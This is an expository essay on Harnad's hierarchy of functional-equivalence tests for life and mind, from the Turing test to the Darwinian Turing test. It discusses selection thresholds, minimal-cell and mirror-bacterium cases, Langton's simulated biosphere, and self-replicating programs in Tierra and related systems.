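# Levels of functional equivalence for judging whether artificial systems are alive or minded

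## Functional equivalence and the levels at which it is tested

Researchers have no accepted theory of what makes something alive or what gives something a mind. This rarely matters, since everybody agrees that a dog is alive and a stone is not, but it starts to matter when people build things that resemble living or thinking creatures. One response is to leave the definition for later and test whether anybody or anything can tell an artificial system from a natural one. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has developed this approach for both life and mind. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, Harnad (1994) argues that a definition of life would have to come after a true theory of life. In the meantime, he proposes a "Darwinian Turing test", under which anything that can live and reproduce among natural species for generations, undetected by natural selection,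 is probably alive.

The Turing test is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who described it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He liked the game because it separated physical from intellectual capacities fairly sharply, so a machine would not be marked down for its appearance. He guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

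*The Annotation Game* (Harnad, 2008), a commentary on Turing's paper, restates the question of whether machines can think as whether they can do what thinkers like us can do, and if so how. We can observe what a machine does in a way that we cannot observe thinking.

### Matching at one level and differing at another

Two systems are functionally equivalent when they do the same things at a stated level of description, whatever they are made of. Most of the difficulty lies in stating the level. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a jam pot that becomes a pencil holder. On a desk, it does everything a wire-mesh pencil holder does. Its maker's intention that it hold jam is only of historical interest, because users, not inventors, settle what an artefact is for, as Dennett (1990) argues in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*. But if the description also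 includes holding hot jam, the two are no longer equivalent, since jam would leak through the mesh, even though neither object has changed.

A comparison can also include the systems' internal workings. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock may show the same time on the same kind of dial, so someone who sees only the dials cannot tell them apart, but someone who looks inside easily can. The grain of a comparison is the level of detail at which it compares two systems.

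Indistinguishability is a separate notion because it depends on the judge. Two systems are indistinguishable when a given judge can detect no difference between them at a given level. The judge may be a person, a bacterium, a statistical test or natural selection, and a less discerning judge will miss differences that a more discerning one would detect. Turing's example compares a digital computer, which moves in discrete steps, with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked continuously. The computer could not predict the exact value the analyser would give for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The two machines work on different principles, but their answers would be distributed so similarly that an interrogator who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell them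 apart.

Functionalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind that explain what minds are in terms of this kind of equivalence. A functionalist holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of. A silicon system could then be in pain if something in it played the right role. Functionalists can disagree about how finely that role must be described.

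One can use the comparison as a test without being a functionalist. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, reads Turing as making a point about what we can know. If we cannot tell two candidates apart, it is arbitrary to say that only one of them has a mind. This does not prove that the candidate has a mind, and Harnad says explicitly that Turing never offered such a proof.

### Building a thing to find out how it works

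The comparison also has a scientific use. Ordinary engineers design things such as bridges and furnaces to perform a desired function, while reverse engineers start with the finished thing and work out how it works. Harnad takes the term "reverse engineering" from Dennett's *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994) and applies it to plants, animals and people, which evolution produced without an engineer. Researchers try to discover how these organisms work by building systems with equivalent capacities, starting with crude partial models and improving them.

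Archaeologists reason in a similar way about objects whose makers are long dead. The Antikythera mechanism, a complex assembly of bronze gears from an ancient shipwreck, was almost certainly a model of the planets' motions. According to Dennett, the evidence is that it would have been a good one, since the rotation periods of its wheels fit what astronomers knew at the time. This reasoning is harder to apply to organisms. The evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin objected that one can always invent a story about what a feature is for. Dennett concedes that a plausible story proves nothing, but answers that such stories yield predictions that can fail. A working model is probably a stricter test than a story, since people can try it out and see what it cannot do.

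This is why Harnad wants the candidate to be man-made. If a natural creature that nobody had built or understood passed the comparison, we might learn nothing about how its capacities arise. Turing was less strict, and wanted to allow for a machine that works although its builders, having used largely experimental methods, cannot satisfactorily describe how it works. Its makers could see such a machine pass without learning much about how it does so.

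Some candidates are purely computational. Harnad describes these as symbol systems, which are sets of symbols with rules that act only on the symbols' shapes. People may be able to interpret the symbols as numbers, chess moves or answers to questions, and the interpretation may fit everything the system does, but the rules make no use of it. Harnad compares this to someone who knows no Chinese using a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The reader can go from entry to entry without ever learning what any of them means. Any machine that applies the same rules to the same symbols performs the same computation, whatever its hardware. Computationalism, which is narrower than functionalism, is the view that mental states are just computational states in this sense. In his Chinese Room argument against it, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who follows rules to answer letters in Chinese that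 he does not understand.

A virtual system is a computation that people can interpret as a living or thinking thing, while a synthetic system is a man-made physical thing that itself has the relevant effects in the world. A simulated forest fire is virtual and heats nothing, however exact the simulation. A man-made process that did what fire does in the woods would be synthetic fire, and Harnad sees no reason to deny that it would be real.

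### Other minds

For Harnad, having a mind means that it feels like something to be the system. Solving equations is not enough, because a system might do that without feeling anything. The other-minds problem is that the only sure way to find out whether something has a mind is to be that thing. Harnad takes it for granted that his neighbour has a mind. He is interested in how our confidence falls as we move to other mammals, invertebrates, micro-organisms, plants and finally artefacts, and in where along that series philosophical doubt becomes real uncertainty.

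The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised this worry in a lecture, saying he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that this standard, taken to its extreme, would prevent each of us from crediting anyone else with thought. People avoid this problem by adopting what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game rather than solipsism.

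Philosophers illustrate the problem with the zombie, a hypothetical creature that has all the functions of one with a mind but feels nothing, so comparing their functions could not tell them apart. Harnad doubts that life involves a similar hidden property beyond function, and suspects that people who sense one are really thinking about minds. If he is right, a close enough functional match could settle more about whether a system is alive than about whether it has a mind.

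### Harnad's five levels

Harnad sorts the comparisons into a hierarchy. The capital T stands for "Turing" and "total", because the candidate must match every capacity of the stated kind. The small t stands for "toy". The table shows the human hierarchy, though Harnad allows that each species could have its own, with toy models of molluscs and mice at the bottom.

| Level | What must match | What may differ | What a failure looks like |
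|---|---|---|---|
| t1 (toy model) | Some part of a creature's capacities, such as playing chess | Everything else | The model cannot do its one task. Even a model that can is easy to tell apart on other tasks |
| T2 (pen pal) | Everything a person can do in written exchange, for a lifetime | Body, senses, internal workings, materials | A letter, perhaps after many years, that no human correspondent would have written |
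| T3 (robot) | Everything a human body can do in the world, language included | Internal workings and materials | The candidate can describe a mug but cannot find or handle one as a person would |
| T4 (internal function) | All of T3, plus internal workings such as neural activity | Materials: the neurons may be synthetic | A brain recording unlike any human one, or a transplanted part that does not work |
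| T5 (physical identity) | Every physical respect that anyone can measure | Origin: one system is man-made, the other natural | Chemical analysis finds a molecule that human bodies do not contain |

The comparison covers more kinds of behavior from t1 to T3, then more of the system's internal workings from T3 to T5. The boundary between T3 and T4 is slightly blurred. Facial expression clearly belongs to T3, and Harnad thinks that blushing, heart rate and pupil dilation arguably do too, while electrical activity in the brain belongs to T4. His labels also changed between the two papers. In 1994 the scale stopped at T4, which covered both synthetic neurons that work like real ones and a match down to the last molecule. The 2001 paper separates these and calls the molecular match T5.

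Harnad calls the hierarchy a scale of decreasing underdetermination. Underdetermination is the situation in which several different explanations or mechanisms fit all the data. With a toy model the choice among mechanisms is very wide: there are many ways to build something that plays chess, and good chess will not reveal which of them resembles the human way. A system that must play chess and also hold a conversation, tie its shoelaces and find its way home has fewer designs open to it, because a design for the whole has to cover all the fragments. From T2 upwards, each level keeps the demands of the one below and adds more. If M(L) is the set of mechanisms that could pass at level L, then

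M(T5) ⊆ M(T4) ⊆ M(T3) ⊆ M(T2).

Moving up a level may not rule out any more mechanisms. Harnad suspects that only a system with the abilities needed for T3 could pass T2, since our use of words seems to depend on our dealings with the things they refer to. If so, the same machines would pass T2 and T3, even though T2 tests far less of what they can do. T5 may also leave more than one mechanism possible. Harnad compares this to a finished physics in which two rival theories each account for every observation, one of them by positing a particle that nobody could observe even in principle.

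The higher levels carry the opposite risk of requiring too much. A match in every neurotransmitter may include details that have nothing to do with having a mind, and nobody knows which details those are. Harnad therefore calls T4 overdetermined and settles on T3, a choice he later supports with a thought experiment about nine artificial people. Choosing T3 does not make the other-minds problem any easier, because even with a molecule-for-molecule copy, only the copy could know whether it felt anything.

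### Level, judge and verdict

Anyone who proposes such a comparison must specify its level, its judge, and what a pass would show. In Turing's game, the level is typed conversation and the judge is an average interrogator who has five minutes. T2 also uses typed conversation, but the judges are real people, any number of them, over a lifetime. Harnad considers this change essential, and says that fooling 70 per cent of people once has no scientific meaning. He also requires that a candidate really have the whole capacity (functional equivalence) and that people be unable to tell it from a person (indistinguishability). These requirements are easy to confuse, but a candidate with very little of the capacity could still pass for a person in a short session with a gullible judge.

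What a pass would show is the most contested of the three. If the builders understand their machine, a pass shows that they have found one mechanism sufficient for the capacity. A pass also leaves that judge without a reason, at that level, to treat the two systems differently. The conclusion that the artificial system is alive, or that it feels, needs a further premise. One such premise is the functionalist view that the right organisation is all there is to a mind. Harnad offers another. In nature, life and mind seem to have "piggy-backed" on certain capacities, so he thinks it seems safe to assume that they will do the same in a synthetic system with equivalent capacities. His one admitted uncertainty is whether a match in outward function is tight enough to bring the necessary inner function with it.

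## A man-made species living among natural ones

As a candidate for artificial life, Harnad imagines creatures that people or machines have built, either as a new species or as a synthetic part of an existing one. These creatures look after themselves, eat natural species and are eaten by them, and survive and reproduce among them for generation after generation. Harnad says someone might then have grounds for calling them unnatural, but surely not for calling them lifeless.

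Harnad's test for whether synthetic creatures are alive is natural selection, which he calls the Blind Watchmaker after a book by the biologist Richard Dawkins. Everything alive today has passed this test, because it comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived and reproduced. If selection did not separate synthetic creatures from natural ones, Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that the synthetic ones were alive, because without a theory of life we could not say what they lacked. An instrument might still tell the two apart, but he thinks a difference that has no effect on selection cannot be essential to life.

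Harnad gives the example of a difference in chemistry. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Suppose that all natural life used left-handed proteins and the synthetic creatures used right-handed ones. Harnad says that even this would not be a reason to call them lifeless, since a feature that all natural life shares may not be part of what makes it alive.

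Harnad describes the criterion as a quick heuristic that is neither necessary nor sufficient for being alive. It is not necessary because the dodo was alive, although it did not survive the arrival of sailors and their animals. It is harder to illustrate that the criterion is not sufficient. Everything known to have met it also descends from earlier living things, so the historical record cannot separate the effect of meeting it from the effect of ancestry. Someone who thinks that ancestry is part of being alive could agree that the synthetic creatures meet the criterion and still deny that they are alive. Harnad would presumably ask what ancestry contributes if it makes no difference to how the creatures function.

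### Without a mind but still alive

If the synthetic creatures felt nothing, they would be zombies, but for Harnad they would be living zombies.

Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, imagines that we have a true and complete physical description of a living system. In his view, it would make no sense to ask whether something that fits the description is really alive or only behaves as if it were, just as nobody with a complete physics would ask whether the planets follow its laws or only move as if they did. The question stays open for minds, because whether a system feels is a further fact beyond its physical description.

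Natural selection cannot settle whether a creature feels anything. Harnad (2000), in *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker*, considers an animal that injures its leg, spares it, and learns to avoid whatever hurt it. An animal with the same mechanisms for detecting damage, sparing the leg and learning would survive and reproduce just as well if it felt nothing, so selection could not favor the animal that feels pain, even though pain seems useful. If being alive required a mind, nobody could find out for certain which creatures were alive. Harnad points out that this would be as much of a problem for natural creatures as for synthetic ones.

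### Ecological match and molecular match

Harnad's equivalent of T3 for life is "transgenerational ecological indistinguishability", which means that a synthetic species lives among other species just as a natural one would, generation after generation. As at T3, its internal workings and materials may differ from those of natural species.

Using natural selection as the test is practical because it doesn't require a complete list of an animal's capacities. In 1993 Harnad complained that researchers knew too little about the ecology and psychology of simpler animals to say what their full capacities were, and so could not tell whether a model had captured them. Under natural selection, a synthetic beetle that lacked an important ability would leave fewer offspring, whether or not an entomologist had thought to test for it.

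Harnad worries, however, that a species might be unable to match at the ecological level without matching at the molecular one. A robot that only has to talk and handle objects can run on batteries, but a species has to obtain energy and produce new members to last. Harnad suggests that this might require "molecular continuity" with the rest of the biosphere, and cites *Beginning of Cellular Life* (1992) by the biophysicist Harold Morowitz. The requirement could arise from feeding, since an animal that lives on grass needs enzymes that fit the molecules in grass, and whatever eats the animal needs enzymes that fit the molecules in the animal. In the 2000 paper, Harnad adds that selection can act on shape too, from plumage down to the molecules of heredity.

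If a candidate had to be equivalent at every level, it could pass only by meeting T4 in the 1994 sense, which includes a match down to the last molecule. Harnad thinks such creatures would be almost as certain to be alive as genetically engineered organisms are.

Harnad still bets on T3. He was not sure that ecological indistinguishability would require a molecular match, and existing models fell so far short of T3 that researchers could safely aim for the outward match first. He expected the attempt to show them which internal details mattered. Copying every molecule from the start would mean copying many useless details, since evolution, as he noted in 2000, rarely produces an optimal design. He also argues that T3 is easier to reach than a molecular match, and that if T3 is not enough, we could never know. This last argument is stronger for minds than for life. If a complete physical description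 leaves out no fact about life, as Harnad argued in 1993, biologists should be able to discover what a T3 creature is missing.

### How small a difference selection can detect

Population geneticists can say roughly how discerning natural selection is. Their simplest model is for haploid organisms, such as bacteria, which carry one copy of each gene. Suppose that synthetic and natural members of a species live together, and that p is the synthetic share of the population. Fitness is the expected number of offspring. If a natural individual has a fitness of 1 and a synthetic one has a fitness of 1 + s, the share in the next generation, which ICTS's *Population Genetics Course* gives in slightly different notation, is

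p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp).

The numerator represents the offspring of the synthetic individuals and the denominator represents everybody's offspring. Subtracting p gives the change in one generation:

Δp = s p(1 − p) / (1 + sp).

If s is zero, the synthetic kind's share stays the same, however different the two kinds are in other ways. If the synthetic kind has a 1% disadvantage (s = −0.01) and starts as half of the population, its share falls to about 49.75% after one generation and to 1% after about 460. The University of British Columbia's *Models of Selection* explains that only relative fitness matters. A drought that halved the number of offspring for both kinds would leave Δp unchanged.

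The equation leaves out chance. In a finite population some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others, so the shares fluctuate even when s is zero. Geneticists call this drift and measure its strength by the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one. Drift alone takes on the order of Ne generations to eliminate one of the two kinds, while selection takes on the order of 1/s, so when s is very small, drift usually eliminates one kind first. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022), in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, put the smallest disadvantage that selection can effectively act on at about 1/Ne in haploids and about 1/(2Ne) in diploids, which carry two copies of each gene, as most animals do.

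Whether selection can act effectively on a small difference between synthetic and natural animals depends on the effective size of the population. Suppose a synthetic animal differs from natural ones in one gene variant, and each copy of the variant lowers its carrier's fitness by two parts in a million. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists effective population sizes of about 100,000 for the house mouse and one million for the fruit fly. In a population like the mouse's, the limit below which selection is ineffective is 1/200,000, or five in a million, so the disadvantage is too small. In a population like the fly's, the limit is 1/2,000,000, or half of one in a million, so selection can act on the variant effectively.

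The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived a formula for the chance that a variant eventually takes over a population. For a harmful variant that starts at a frequency of one half, the chance is 1/(1 + e^(2Ne|s|)). The worse variant would take over about 40% of the time in the mouse population, not far from the 50% expected by luck alone, but only about 2% of the time in the fly population. An imposter that could pass in the mouse population would therefore be very likely to fail in the fly population.

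Lynch and colleagues estimate that the limit ranges from about one in a hundred million for the smallest eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) to about one in a hundred thousand for the largest. Large organisms tend to have small effective populations, so natural selection would weed out slight disadvantages less effectively in a synthetic whale than in a synthetic yeast.

In bacteria, the ecological test can be strict enough to detect a tiny change in a single molecule. According to Lynch and colleagues, a cell uses the energy of about 100 ATP molecules on one extra, useless base pair of DNA, and about 10 billion to build a cell the size of *E. coli*. The extra base pair is therefore a disadvantage of about one in a hundred million, which selection can barely act on even in the largest bacterial populations. To pass at the ecological level, an artificial version of such an organism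 must closely match the energy use of the natural one's molecules, though a different molecule that used the same energy and worked as well would pass.

The equation also shows that the word "undetected" is ambiguous. If a synthetic kind did better than the natural one, it would spread, and selection would detect the difference just as surely as if the synthetic kind had died out. Strictly speaking, the synthetic kind would then be distinguishable from the natural one, although it would easily pass Harnad's filter. Survival seems the more sensible requirement for deciding whether something is alive, since spreading rapidly doesn't make an organism less alive, as the rabbits that overran Australia show. Survival is also all that selection can test in an entirely new species, which has no natural counterpart to compete with.

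### Equal fitness with different workings

Fitness sums up an organism's whole life in one number. An animal that lays 100 eggs, of which 2% survive, has two surviving offspring, and so does an animal that lays four eggs, of which half survive. If the two kinds lived in the same population and took equally long to breed, selection would not change their proportions, but anyone watching them nest could tell them apart.

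Success under natural selection is weaker evidence of functional equivalence than Harnad's 2000 paper suggests. The paper equates being indistinguishable in Turing's sense with being indistinguishable by natural selection. Creatures that do all the same things should have the same fitness, at least if doing them takes the same resources, but creatures can also have the same fitness while doing different things.

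*Evolution of a minimal cell* (Moger-Reischer, Glass and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on how a partly man-made bacterium evolves. The experiment used a strain of *Mycoplasma mycoides* with a synthetic genome that researchers had cut from 901 genes to 493, close to the minimum it needs to live. No other organism that grows in pure laboratory culture has such a small genome. The experiment compared this strain with its parent strain, whose genome is also synthetic but nearly complete.

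The researchers kept four populations of each strain in test tubes of rich medium at 37 °C. Every day for 300 days they moved 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiplied about a hundredfold. This came to about 2,000 generations. To measure fitness, they mixed each strain with a fluorescent version of the parent strain and compared how much the two had grown after 24 hours:

W = ln(N₁/N₀) / ln(C₁/C₀).

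N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of cells of the tested strain at the start and end, and C₀ and C₁ are the same counts for the fluorescent competitor. The researchers then rescaled the results so that the unevolved parent strain had a fitness of 1.

Removing the genes had reduced the minimal cell's fitness by 53%. By the end of the experiment, its average fitness was 0.998, statistically indistinguishable from the original parent strain's fitness of 1. By this measure, the minimal cell had adapted 39% faster than the parent strain. But the parent populations had improved too, and they would probably still have outcompeted the evolved minimal cell.

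The two cells were equally fit but differed in many ways that fitness scores alone don't show. The minimal cell had a little over half as many genes as the parent cell. The unevolved parent cells were about 439 nanometres across, while the minimal cells were about 305 and hardly changed in size as they evolved. Adaptive mutations also appeared in different genes. One mutation, in a cell-division gene called *ftsZ*, helped both strains, but it made the parent cells 25% wider and the minimal cells 19% narrower.

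The fitness measurement was fairly crude. With four populations per strain, the researchers could not have detected a fitness difference of one part in a million. The cultures never fell below about 20 million cells, so selection could in principle have acted on differences smaller than that over many generations.

The experiment suggests that a man-made organism need not match its natural counterpart from the start. The cell adapted quickly, even though it had so few spare genes that almost any mutation might have broken something essential. *Evolution recovers the fitness of Acinetobacter baylyi strains with large deletions* (Gifford, Suárez and Barrick, 2024) reports that another bacterium could also recover fitness after losing large pieces of its genome, partly through mutations specific to the piece it had lost.

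This success is of limited use for Harnad's purpose, because he wants people to build organisms in order to understand them. *Trimming the genomic fat* recounts that the researchers who made the minimal genome began with a design based on existing knowledge, which did not produce a living cell. They succeeded after disrupting genes to find out which ones the cell could do without. In the evolution experiment, a quarter of the genes on which selection acted in the minimal cell coded for proteins of unknown function. Builders learn less about how life works from a pass when evolution has done more of the work.

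The cells were also only partly man-made. Researchers created the parent strain by putting a synthetic chromosome into a living cell of a related species, according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*. The rest of the cell came from existing life, so the experiment cannot settle Harnad's worry about molecular continuity. The cells did not have to find food in the wild or escape predators either.

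### Four candidates

A mule eats, avoids danger and is plainly alive, but it almost never has foals. The criterion would therefore give the wrong answer if applied to individual animals, and it makes sense only for kinds of creature that continue over generations. A farmer who worked with a synthetic mule and a natural one for years would also be a better judge of the two than selection, which could not compare them. If neither has any offspring, both have a fitness of zero, and their relative fitness is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

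Viruses reproduce over many generations, and selection acts on them as it does on animals. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* describes the fate of new influenza variants with the same two quantities, the selection coefficient (s) and the effective population size (Ne). It also warns that a variant can become more common through luck, so a rise in its share does not prove that selection favoured it. But a virus particle does not eat, and it needs a host cell's machinery to copy itself. Harnad says that a species fails if it cannot obtain the energy it needs to sustain itself. It is unclear whether a virus fails on this count, because the particle needs hardly any energy between infections, and a tapeworm also lives at its host's expense.

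Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, and the Darwinian Turing test cannot settle the question. If a man-made virus were indistinguishable from a natural one, we would have no reason to call one alive and the other not, but we would still not know whether they were alive. In every comparison of this kind, a match lets us apply what we already believe about the natural system to the synthetic one, but it does not show whether that belief is correct.

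A robot might run on sunlight, collect metal and build more robots like itself. Harnad would not object to the metal, since in 1993 he allowed that synthetic life might use radically different materials and principles. If the copies varied slightly and passed their variations on, selection could act on the robots as it does on animals. They might persist for thousands of generations and so pass the filter. They would still be ecologically distinguishable from every natural species, since nothing could eat them and no known organism lives as they do. Depending on people for some parts would not obviously disqualify them, because maize also depends on people to sow it.

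Harnad would probably ask anyone who denied that the robots were alive what they lacked. A critic could answer that the robots share neither ancestry nor chemistry with other living things. Without a theory of life, neither side can show whether these differences matter. Harnad would not count a computer simulation of the robots as a candidate for life, because it would not collect real sunlight or metal.

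A mirror-image bacterium would be close to a real version of Harnad's right-handed protein example. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues judged in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024) that the capability was probably at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should create such an organism because it could cause widespread and irreversible harm.

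Researchers expect that a mirror bacterium on its own would function exactly as its natural counterpart does, provided its nutrients were also mirror images or had no handedness. It would grow, divide and evolve. If the natural bacterium is alive, it is hard to see why the mirror version would not be.

Among other organisms, a mirror bacterium would behave very differently from its natural counterpart. The viruses that infect natural bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to consume it. It would be worse at using many natural nutrients, because they also have a handedness. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to respond to it properly, a concern that two of the paper's authors later repeated in an article for Think Global Health. Natural selection could therefore affect the two bacteria differently. The mirror bacterium might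 leave fewer offspring because of hunger, or more because fewer organisms would prey on it.

Harnad recognized part of this difficulty in 1994. He noted that the synthetic creatures' right-handed proteins would prevent them from eating natural creatures or serving as their food, but asked readers to ignore this. If we take it into account, his creatures still seem to be alive, but they are ecologically distinguishable from natural ones.

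The case also partly supports his worry about molecular continuity. Bacteria deal with their food, viruses and predators through contact between molecules, so a synthetic bacterium whose molecules had the wrong handedness could hardly pass for a natural one among other organisms. At least for bacteria, this counts against Harnad's bet that an ecological match would not require a molecular one, although not every molecule need match. This does not count against his view that something with very different chemistry could be alive.

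## A simulated biosphere

The computer scientist Christopher Langton, who organised the first workshop on artificial life in 1987, once asked Harnad, in a pub in Flanders, to imagine that programmers could encode the state of the Earth at about the time life began and the rules by which living things evolve, then run the program. Simulated cells would appear, then invertebrates, mammals and people, and eventually a simulated Langton and Harnad having the same conversation. A fast computer could run ahead to the day, decades later, when one had convinced the other. Langton asked how Harnad could deny that this simulated life was real.

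Harnad accepted that such a simulation was possible in principle, and that every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in it. This made the challenge harder to answer, because he could not object that the simulation left something out or was too coarse. The programmers could add whatever was missing and make the simulation as detailed as anyone liked, down to single molecules.

### Harnad's answer

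Harnad accepts the premise because of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that computation captures everything mathematicians mean by a mechanical procedure. He extends the thesis to physics, arguing that a computer can simulate any physical system, exactly if the system moves in discrete steps and as closely as we like if it is continuous. He calls the simulation and the system formally equivalent.

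Formal equivalence depends on somebody's interpretation. In 1993 Harnad gave the example of a complete simulation of the solar system. To represent the Earth's mass, the computer might store the number 5.97 × 10²⁴. People who know the code can read this as a mass in kilograms and use it to work out where the Earth will be next year. But the computer doesn't get heavier, and nothing inside it orbits anything. The real Earth has its mass whether or not anybody interprets it. Harnad compared the simulation to a book, which could describe the planets with perfect accuracy but would not contain them.

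Making a simulation more convincing doesn't turn it into the thing it simulates. Harnad imagines connecting a program that simulates a forest fire to equipment that produces the sight, sound, smell and heat of a fire for a human audience. Once people knew where the sensations came from, they would not call it a forest fire. A real forest fire burns real trees and can spread to the next wood. The program alone is equivalent to a fire only for our intellects, and with the equipment it is equivalent only for our senses.

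Harnad says that Langton's simulation would be formally equivalent to the biosphere but not functionally equivalent to it in the world. Programmers who added a missing property would only be adding more symbols for people to interpret. A simulated rabbit cannot feed a real fox, so it would differ from a real rabbit at once under natural selection. The simulated conversation would not settle whether anything in the computer was alive, because an accurately simulated Harnad would give the real Harnad's arguments either way.

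Harnad limits his argument to machines that manipulate discrete symbols. He would count a system that obeys the same differential equations as a living thing as synthetic life. This seems too generous. For small swings, the angle θ of a pendulum of length ℓ obeys

θ″ = −(g/ℓ)θ,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The charge q in a circuit with a coil of inductance L and a capacitor of capacitance C obeys

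q″ = −q/(LC).

A one-metre pendulum takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. The charge in a circuit with an inductance of 1 henry and a capacitance of 0.1 farad oscillates with about the same period. The equations have the same form, but nothing in the circuit swings, so the circuit is not a synthetic pendulum by the standard Harnad applies to fire. It would be more consistent to judge every system, discrete or continuous, by whether it has the relevant effects in the world.

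### A simulated cell

Harnad concedes that a simulation could in principle teach us everything we need to know to build a synthetic living thing. He calls such a simulation an oracle because people can consult it about the real system. So if he is right, biologists who use simulations would only have to give up the claim that the simulation itself is alive.

In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues simulated JCVI-syn3A, a close relative of the minimal cell in the evolution experiment. They took the cell's geometry from electron microscope images and calculated how its metabolism, gene expression and growth would change over time. The simulated cell doubled in about 105 minutes, as the real one does. A more detailed version tracked the positions of molecules in three dimensions, but covered only the first 20 minutes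 of the cell cycle. The same group later simulated the whole cycle in three dimensions, including division into two daughter cells.

If the simulation were accurate enough, no statistical test could distinguish its measurements from a laboratory's. Anyone who could examine the two systems would still tell them apart easily. One real cell becomes 128 after seven doublings, which take a little over 12 hours, and the cells use up sugar from the flask as they grow. A simulation that followed every daughter cell for as long would produce data about 128 cells but use up no real sugar, and nobody says that the simulated bacterium is alive.

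The agreement with experiment is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the researchers used measurements of real cells to build the model. Biologists do not know what many of the minimal cell's genes do, so for now they cannot build the complete oracle Harnad has in mind.

### Why life is more tempting than fire

Harnad wonders why anyone needs to be told that simulated life is not alive, when nobody needs to be told that a simulated fire is not burning. In 1994 he answered that we can see that the fire is not burning, but neither our senses nor our instruments can detect life or a mind, so we are free to imagine them in a simulation. Being unobservable cannot be the whole explanation, because, as he had pointed out a year earlier, we cannot observe gravity or quarks either, and a simulated universe would contain neither.

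His suspicion that people are really thinking about minds is more convincing, since it would explain why they see life in a simulation that seems to contain a mind. The computer game *Creatures*, released in the 1990s, offers some support. Players hatch, feed and teach simulated animals called norns, each with its own simulated brain of about 1,000 neurons. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (1998) writes that all but the most hard-headed players talked to the norns as though they were alive. Some mourned a norn's death, although they could hatch another by pressing a button. The norns' chemistry was crude, with 255 substances that did not correspond to any real molecules. Presumably nobody mourns the simulated bacterium, which is a far better model of a living thing but has no face and does not learn its name.

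### Life as organisation

Strong artificial life is the view that people can create real life in a computer as well as model it. Langton held that life depends on how matter is organised, not on what the matter is. Langton (1986) worked with cellular automata, grids of cells that change state according to the states of their neighbours. Patterns can move through such a grid and interact. He suggested that these patterns could do many of the jobs molecules do in a living cell, and that artificial life was therefore a distinct possibility in cellular automata.

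A defender of this view can answer the comparison with fire by pointing out that some properties survive simulation. If a program simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25, it gets 42, and this answer is as good as the calculator's. A simulated calculation is a calculation because calculating means getting from some symbols to others by a rule, whatever the machine is made of. Burning does not survive simulation because it means doing something to particular kinds of matter. The example of fire therefore doesn't refute Langton unless Harnad also shows that being alive is more like burning than like adding.

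In *Learning from functionalism* (1992), the philosopher Elliott Sober separates two uses of computers in biology. Biologists can use them to explore mathematical models that are too hard to solve directly. A more ambitious idea is that something in the computer might itself be alive. Successfully exploring a model does not show that anything in the computer is alive, as the simulated bacterium illustrates.

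In *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, Langton wrote that growing, reproducing and responding to its surroundings does not prove that a thing is alive, any more than being black proves that it is a raven. He thought that an artefact gets its purpose from whoever assembled it, while an organism comes from others of its kind and has its own purpose. But if people assembled a machine that then reproduced and evolved, he believed that its descendants would acquire purposes that nobody had given them. On this view, a program that copies itself might be a better candidate for life than an exact simulation of a bacterium.

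### Programs that copy themselves

The biologist Thomas Ray wrote a system called Tierra to produce such programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray says he aimed to synthesise life, not simulate it. He counted a system as living if it replicated itself and was capable of open-ended evolution.

Tierra is a virtual computer whose memory usually has room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with one handwritten program of 80 instructions, which finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory and copies itself there. Random errors alter some of the copies. When the memory is about 80% full, the system starts removing programs, and those that are old or make many errors tend to go first.

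Ray designed the first program only to copy itself, but parasites evolved. One parasite arose when a single bit changed in instruction 42. The altered program identified a point in its middle as its end, so it measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without the instructions for copying. These offspring could reproduce only by running a neighbour's copying instructions. Programs of 79 instructions then evolved, and some were resistant to the parasites. Other programs took over parasites that ran their instructions and made the parasites copy them instead.

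Self-replicating programs can also appear without a handwritten ancestor. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, so a program had 2.5 instructions on average. The computer repeatedly joined two programs at random, ran them as one, separated them and put them back. While running, they could overwrite themselves and each other. Nothing in the system rewarded copying. Even so, stable self-replicators appeared in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. If S is a self-replicator and F is the program it meets, the result is

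S + F → 2S.

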